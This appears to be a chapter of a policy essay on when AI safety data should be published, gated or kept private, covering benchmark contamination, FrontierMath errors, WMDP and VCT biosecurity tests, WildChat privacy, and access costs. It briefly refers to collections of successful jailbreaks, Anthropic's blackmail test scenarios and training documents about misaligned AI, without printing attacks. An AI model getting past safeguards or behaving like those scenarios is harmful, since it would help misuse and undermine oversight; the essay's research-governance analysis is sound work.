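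Keeping a held-out set private gives stronger protection. MLCommons did this with AILuminate, the successor to its v0.5 safety benchmark. AILuminate has about 24,000 prompts, half for practice and half hidden for official scores. MLCommons published a sample of 1,200 practice prompts. If a model gave unsafe answers to 2% of the practice prompts and 8% of the hidden ones, its developer had probably trained on the practice set. Equal scores are harder to interpret, because the model could be safe in general, or the developer could have trained it on many prompts of the same style, as Anthropic did with its blackmail scenarios.

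Hidden questions can also leak while people are writing or using them. METR paid contributors for agent tasks and told them to post nothing about the tasks on the public web. They also had to keep files on services such as Google Drive fully private, with no link that anyone could open. Contributors who used ChatGPT had to turn off their chat history. METR asked them to avoid other AI assistants, including Claude, unless they could make sure the provider would not train on their conversations.

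These rules take little effort to follow, but METR can't easily check whether hundreds of people follow them at home. One potential contributor also pointed out that if METR published a paper about its tasks, somebody would eventually post solutions. METR replied that it would probably not publish full details of every task, though it might share them privately with researchers. Running a private test can also expose its questions, because if a model is available only through its developer's servers, the tester has to send the questions there. The tester can withhold the answers, but still has to trust the developer not to save the questions and write its own answers.

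An organiser who expects leaks can replace the questions regularly. Timing alone can rule out some contamination. Kutasov and colleagues chose models that had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenarios, so their pretraining data could not have described the scenarios. But new questions cost money every year, and a fall in scores might only mean that the new questions are harder. Keeping some old questions makes the scores easier to compare, but those are the questions most likely to have leaked.

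Some mathematics tests don't need an answer key. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos*, from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a set of 68 unsolved problems on which a model must write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. No solution can leak until someone finds one. Someone still has to translate each problem into Lean correctly, and Epoch AI used AI to translate 18 of the 68. Few safety tests could work this way, because no program can prove that an agent's behaviour was honest.

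### Errors in a private benchmark

Keeping a test set secret also hides its mistakes. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's main set of very difficult mathematics problems, has 338 problems, of which only 12 are public. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version followed on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, which together make up 42% of the original 350.

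By then, people had been citing FrontierMath scores for about a year and a half. A model can't get credit for a right answer if the answer key is wrong, so errors of this kind tend to make models look weaker than they are. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the new version showed a significant increase in AI's mathematical ability. If a test of dangerous abilities had similar errors, a developer could release a model that was more capable than they believed.

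Publishing the problems might have exposed the errors sooner, since any mathematician who worked through a faulty problem could have reported it. But SWE-bench Verified was public, and OpenAI's audit still came 18 months after its release. OpenAI then recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro's public part are broken. Public tests can contain as many errors as private ones, and someone still has to check them. For SWE-bench Pro, five engineers reviewed every task that OpenAI's software had flagged.

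More people can check a test set for errors when it is public. OpenAI could audit the public part of SWE-bench Pro without the makers' permission, and anyone who doubts its estimate can examine the same tasks. With FrontierMath, most people had to wait for Epoch to find and announce the errors. Epoch deserves credit for doing so, but another organisation might have preferred not to look. AI reviewers are making private checks cheaper, which weakens this argument for openness a little, but someone independent still needs to decide whether the checks were good enough.

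### Who else can see the questions?

A private test also raises the question of whether access is fair. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, but Epoch AI did not disclose this until December 2024, when OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 25%, far above any earlier model. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying for them or that OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions. Epoch later apologised for not disclosing this sooner and said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material. Epoch now states on the benchmark's page that OpenAI has exclusive access to a subset of the benchmark.

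Doubts about the scores continued in early 2025. In a discussion of *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, someone from Epoch said its own run of o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, had scored 11%. Epoch could not say exactly what caused the higher scores reported for the model, but suggested more computing power, extra tools or taking the most common answer from many attempts. Any of these could explain the gap without contamination.

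None of this is evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, but outsiders could not check because they had neither the problems nor OpenAI's training data. A company can also benefit from access without breaking a promise not to train, for example by using the problems to choose between versions of a model. A safety test that one developer paid for and could see would invite the same suspicion, even if everyone behaved well. The organiser can reduce this suspicion by telling contributors about the arrangement before they start, keeping part of the test hidden from all developers, and reporting scores on that part separately.

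### Reusing the data that people worry about

Open data also lets other researchers repeat a result and use the data for new work. Tice and colleagues released their models, their questions and about 11 billion tokens of invented documents, including the ones about misaligned AI. This was a risk if such documents are harmful, but it let OpenAI try the same material on a more advanced model two months later and find that the effects mostly faded. If the documents had stayed private, people would have had much less reason to doubt that the original results applied to the models companies sell.

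How much to publish depends on what the data is for. Contamination isn't a reason to withhold preference labels or examples of good behaviour, because developers are supposed to train on them. Transcripts of misbehaviour can usually be published in an encrypted archive with a canary string, unless they reveal something that people or models could misuse. A test that developers compete on needs a hidden part, but its maker can publish the scoring code and a representative sample, and let an independent reviewer examine the rest.

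The maker can also publish hidden questions once new ones have replaced them. Outsiders could then look for errors and repeat the old results, and later models could train on the questions without affecting any score still in use. This scrutiny would come too late to catch errors like FrontierMath's while people were relying on the scores, but the maker would still have a reason to check the questions carefully, because other people would eventually read them.

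## When is safety data too dangerous or too private to publish?

Some safety data can harm people outside the research by spreading dangerous knowledge, helping someone misuse a model, or exposing the people whose conversations it contains. Each harm needs its own remedy, because deleting names does not make instructions for growing a virus safer, and a biologist who checks for hazardous methods may overlook a home address.

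### Dangerous knowledge

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a public benchmark of knowledge that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes its 4,157 multiple-choice questions, which cost over $200,000 to develop, or about $48 each. AI companies already had similar private tests, but these covered few risks and outside researchers could not use them. Li and colleagues particularly wanted to help research on unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model after training.

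The team wanted questions that test knowledge close to what an attacker would need, without the most hazardous details. It immediately excluded questions that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more experts then checked each biology and chemistry question, and the team took legal advice on US export controls. The team removed 122 biology questions, about 7% of the biology total, and kept them as a private test.

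Two models scored about as well on the private questions as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. Unlearning reduced accuracy on the public questions from 65.5% to 29.3% for one model and from 76.3% to 30.9% for the other, when guessing would give 25%. Researchers can therefore study the removal of hazardous knowledge without seeing the most hazardous material, at least with these models and this method. These scores don't show whether the published questions are harmless, and Li and colleagues relied on the experts' judgement for that.

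SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that also worked on WMDP, chose differently for its Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) and shared the questions selectively. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* quotes Anthropic's description of the test as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum", an industry body. The test has 322 questions about laboratory problems, often with a photograph of a failed experiment. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed over 500 questions from their own work. Other experts reviewed them, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer with a web search. It also left out a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous.

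The makers of both tests filtered out the most dangerous material, so the different decisions are better explained by how much a reader could learn from the remaining questions. Many of WMDP's biology questions come from open-access papers, while SecureBio chose questions for VCT whose answers are hard to find. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) makes a related distinction between WMDP's theory and VCT's practical problems. The case for restricting VCT isn't overwhelming, since SecureBio says that all the techniques it covers are standard ones that scientists use every day for beneficial research. Keeping the answers out of training data is another good reason to restrict it.

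The restriction makes surprising results harder to check. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions chosen to match their expertise, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. SecureBio thinks leading models have learned the consensus of many specialists, but it also found a few questions on which the models' answers consistently differed from the answer key. An outside virologist would need to see those questions to judge which answers were correct.

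A restricted test can still be informative if its makers describe it well. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists VCT among the three benchmarks developers use most in their biological risk reports. It argues that people can interpret benchmark scores because they can usually examine example questions, whereas developers' other biological tests come with too little information.

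### Five levels for biological data

WMDP and VCT each needed a separate decision, but *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes general rules for laboratory data that people could use to train biological AI models. It sorts the data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on how much the data could help a model acquire dangerous abilities.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Main control on access |
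|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics move between species or escape detection | Proof of identity |
| 3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause disease or resist treatment | Approval of each use |
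| 4 | What makes potential pandemic viruses more dangerous than their known forms | Screening in advance |

At levels 3 and 4, researchers would work inside a trusted research environment, a secure computer system to which they send their code. They could take away results that pass a check, but not the data.

Scientists would classify a project before collecting any data, and a committee would review their decision by a guaranteed deadline. The scientists could appeal to an independent body. A new board of experts would write the rules, which would cover companies as well as publicly funded laboratories.

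Some evidence suggests that withholding data limits what a model can do. Developers left certain viral data out of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, and found that the models did worse on tasks involving viruses. When other researchers trained Evo 2 on viruses that infect people, it got better at predicting how the virus behind COVID-19 might escape immunity. Developers therefore can't solve the problem just by leaving data out of their own models, because anyone who has the data can add it back through further training. This is also a weakness in the proposal, which covers only new data and leaves existing collections open.

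Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may be wrong. They assume that the greatest danger comes from experiments linking a virus's genes to its behaviour, but several models already predict how well a virus will thrive from genetic sequences alone. If sequences are enough, the rules would have to restrict much more data to have the same effect.

A pandemic would be a hard test of any such system. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a largely sympathetic post, points out that scientists shared the first genome of the virus on 10 January 2020. Moderna and BioNTech were designing vaccines before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March, and some of the studies they drew on might have fallen under level 3 or 4. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions during a serious outbreak, but in January 2020 a panel would have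 had to decide before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was. An automatic exemption for new outbreaks would be faster, but nobody could undo it if the panel later disagreed.

Restrictions could also fragment biological data further. Judd (2026) argues in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* that American biological data is already split between incompatible systems, which holds back research. Judd's solution is also a form of managed access, so the argument supports common standards, not complete openness.

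Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. Bloomfield and colleagues say only that the researchers endorsed controls on data to prevent harmful uses of AI, so it's unclear how many would accept these particular levels.

### Attacks that help both sides

A collection of successful attacks contains inputs that got a model to do something its developer had tried to prevent. The developer can run them against each new version, train the model to resist them and look for a common weakness. Outside researchers can use them to check the developer's claims. Attackers can also copy any that still work. If a developer blocks 95% of 1,000 published attacks, the model is much safer, but attackers can still use the other 50.

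The case for publishing attacks is stronger once a developer has fixed the weakness, because they are then more useful to researchers than to attackers. Delaying publication until the fix works for models that run only on the developer's servers. It gives much less protection if people have downloaded the model, because nobody can repair all the copies.

AISI and Gray Swan reserved the full set of attacks from their 2025 contest for its co-sponsors, but paying to sponsor a contest is a poor test of who can be trusted with them. The organisers could also have let other researchers apply for access, or set a date for publishing attacks that no longer worked.

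Organisers can also make publication the default and allow exceptions. SafeBench required entrants to put their code and data on GitHub by default, according to its announcement, *$250K in Prizes*. If an entry dealt with a dangerous capability, the Center for AI Safety would review case by case whether to release the data. Under this approach, whoever wants secrecy has to justify it, which suits a contest meant to produce shared benchmarks. But the announcement gave no criteria for the review, so a team with a sensitive idea could not predict how its data would be treated. All eight winning datasets are public, including two about hacking, so they don't show how an exception would have worked.

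### Conversations that contain personal details

Records of ordinary use show what people ask chatbots for, including things they shouldn't. *WildVis* (2024) describes a tool for exploring such records and lists research on chatbot misuse as one of the tool's applications. One of the tool's main sources is WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The Allen Institute for AI and its partners offered free access to the chatbot to people who agreed to share their chats, then published over a million of the conversations.

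To protect these people, *WildChat* (2024) omits personal details, replaces each internet address with a code and gives locations only down to the state. The institute's lawyers reviewed every release, and the makers concluded that nobody could feasibly trace a conversation back to an individual.

This was too confident. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), later studies found sensitive information still in the data, and the makers took steps to remove it after the researchers told them. Software can find most names and email addresses, but it may miss someone who mentions a rare illness, a small town and an unusual job. *Trust No Bot* (2024), a study of what people disclose to chatbots, also warns that the free service may have attracted people with especially sensitive or forbidden requests.

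The codes create another risk, because conversations from the same internet address have the same code. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) used them to track how people's habits changed across 2.5 million conversations from 1.8 million addresses. The codes would also help someone connect a name in one conversation with a medical problem in another. Changing the codes every month would reduce this risk, but researchers could then follow people only within each month.

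WildChat's users agreed to share their conversations, but the relatives and colleagues they wrote about did not. Correcting the public file doesn't correct the copies people have already downloaded. On the other hand, the study of habits relied mainly on Microsoft's Bing Copilot logs, which can't be released, so Microsoft's outside critics can't examine them. WildChat let the researchers repeat the analysis on data that anyone can check.

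### Applying for access

Gated access is a compromise between publication and secrecy, and the simplest gate is an online form. Hugging Face's *Gated datasets* explains that applicants must share their contact details and accept the owner's terms. The owner can approve people automatically or one at a time, and people who are rejected can't apply again. The owner can also withdraw access at any point, but this doesn't delete files that people have already downloaded.

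Access forms can be quick. WMDP requires one for the biology papers that researchers use to test unlearning. Applicants list their institutions and collaborators and agree not to share the files with anyone else. SecureBio asks them to get in touch if the files haven't arrived within 24 hours. The terms depend mostly on trust, since SecureBio can't see what happens on an applicant's computer.

Medical researchers have worked under strict controls on data access for longer. *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data* (Learned, Durbin and colleagues, 2019) describes how a team at the University of California, Santa Cruz, gathered 11,239 tumour samples from public collections. Simple applications for access took two to three months on average, and harder ones took up to six. University lawyers had to review the terms. One request to a Canadian partner took more than six months and needed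 approval from Canada's finance ministry.

The team waited 12 months for another set of data. An early estimate put the cost of analysing it and related samples on the owner's computers at over $50,000, though the team negotiated a lower price for a pilot. The team was refused data from a 2017 paper because the data was due to appear on a new platform, but it still wasn't there 14 months later. The team usually couldn't judge the quality of data before getting access, and it spent about 350 hours on samples that turned out to be unusable.

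Long waits are still normal for some medical data. Anyone requesting patient records from the Netherlands Cancer Institute can expect a first reply in four to six weeks and a total wait of four to six months, according to *Real-world clinical utility of tumor whole-genome sequencing in solid cancers*.

Large institutions can absorb these delays more easily. Learned and colleagues concluded that the process puts small, poorly funded projects at a disadvantage. *Genomics and Privacy* points out that access often requires authorisation from an ethics board, while open data places almost no burden on laboratories of any size. Independent researchers may not have an ethics board. In interviews for *The need to redefine genomic data sharing*, researchers said they could get data quickly only from open databases, their own institution or collaborators, which favours people with good connections.

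This is good evidence that gates can exclude people, but Learned and colleagues describe only one team's experience, so they can't give a general refusal rate. Safety datasets rarely involve patients' genomes, so their owners could often use a simpler process.

A trusted research environment enforces much more than a form does because the data never leaves it. OpenSAFELY lets researchers analyse English health records this way. These systems are expensive, particularly if people want to train AI models inside them, and the owner has to check the outputs. For a few hundred test questions, running other people's models and sending back the scores would probably be cheaper for the owner.

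### Does restriction raise the price?

Restricting a dataset can take away part of the maker's reward. *An open access pilot freely sharing cancer genomic data* states that researchers use controlled data less often than open data, which probably means fewer citations too. NeurIPS also accepts gated datasets only under narrow conditions. Let d be the reputation a maker loses through restriction, and g the extra cost of running the gate. The condition for contributing becomes

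m + (r − d) + pB ≥ c + g

The expected payment, pB, therefore has to rise by d + g to keep the maker equally willing. Suppose a maker values the work itself at $5,000 and the reputation it brings at $7,000. If the work costs $10,000, they will do it unpaid. If restricting the data reduces the value of the reputation by $5,000 and adds $1,000 in costs, they need an expected payment of at least $4,000. A guaranteed fee of $4,000 would be enough, but a prize with an 8% chance of winning would have to be $50,000. Restricted data is therefore better suited to fees and contracts than to contests.

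Programmes that wanted private data paid for it, as METR did with its bounty for AI agent tasks that would be kept secret. In a guide for question writers, SecureBio promised to pay for every completed question, with no minimum number. It also offered a $200 bonus for recommending a specialist who then supplied at least five questions good enough to keep.

But organisers also spend a lot on data they intend to publish, as they did for WMDP and Humanity's Last Exam, because expert time is expensive either way. None of these programmes offered the same work on both open and restricted terms, so we can't tell from them how much of the price was compensation for lost credit.

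Makers may lose fairly little by restricting their data if they can publish a paper about it. SecureBio kept VCT's questions restricted but still got public recognition when leading developers adopted the test. It mainly lost citations from people who would have reused the questions. Researchers who want to build on the test also depend on SecureBio's cooperation. In March 2025, Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* (2025) recorded a $37,000 grant for SecureBio to measure how groups of experts perform on the test. Outsiders could not have done this study without access to the questions.

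Restricting the data may even lower the price some contributors ask. SecureBio let its question writers remain anonymous, and a virologist might prefer not to be named on a list of sensitive laboratory problems. Others would refuse to write such questions for a public file at any price. For such contributors, d is negative or m is higher when the data is restricted. An organiser should ask potential contributors which terms they prefer before assuming that secrecy requires extra pay.

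### How to decide what to release

Suppose a university team asks volunteers to test whether chatbots will help with dangerous biology. It collects 3,000 conversations, and in 600 of them the volunteers get past a model's safeguards. The team could follow six steps to decide what to release.

1. **Look for dangerous knowledge.** For each conversation, ask what a reader could do with it that they couldn't do already. Two outside biologists read the 600 successes and a sample of the failures, since a volunteer may have typed something hazardous into a failed attempt. They find 40 conversations with dangerous details that are hard to get elsewhere.
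2. **Remove personal details.** The team deletes names and the codes that link one person's conversations. Another 100 conversations would still identify somebody.
3. **Test the attacks again.** Of the remaining conversations, 260 contain attacks that still work on a current model. The team reports these to the developers.
4. **Choose the least restrictive access that would prevent the harm.** The table below shows the result.
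5. **Check whether the public part is still useful.** The team compares several models on the public and withheld parts, as Li and colleagues did. If the results differ, it explains how.
6. **Set rules for the gate.** The team names a person outside the project to decide on applications within two weeks, and another to hear appeals. It judges applicants on their plans and doesn't require a university post.

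| Part of the collection | Conversations | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biological details | 40 | Keep private and publish only the results |
| Details that identify someone | 100 | Keep private, or delete if the research no longer needs them |
| Attacks that still work | 260 | Gated access, with a review after six months |
| Everything else | 2,600 | Publish |

At the six-month review, the team can publish the attacks that developers have blocked. For attacks on models that people can download, it has to judge whether the research benefit outweighs the harm, because waiting longer won't fix the existing copies. When the team can't decide whether to publish a conversation, it should start with gated access, because it can't retract the file once it's public. Gated files also need a review date, because otherwise nobody may get round to opening them.

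If both biologists spend five minutes on each of the 600 successes, they need 100 hours, or $10,000 at $100 an hour. Fifty applications a year at half an hour each would cost another $2,500. A funder that wants the data shared should include these costs in the original grant. Otherwise, the team's cheapest choice is to keep all 3,000 conversations private.
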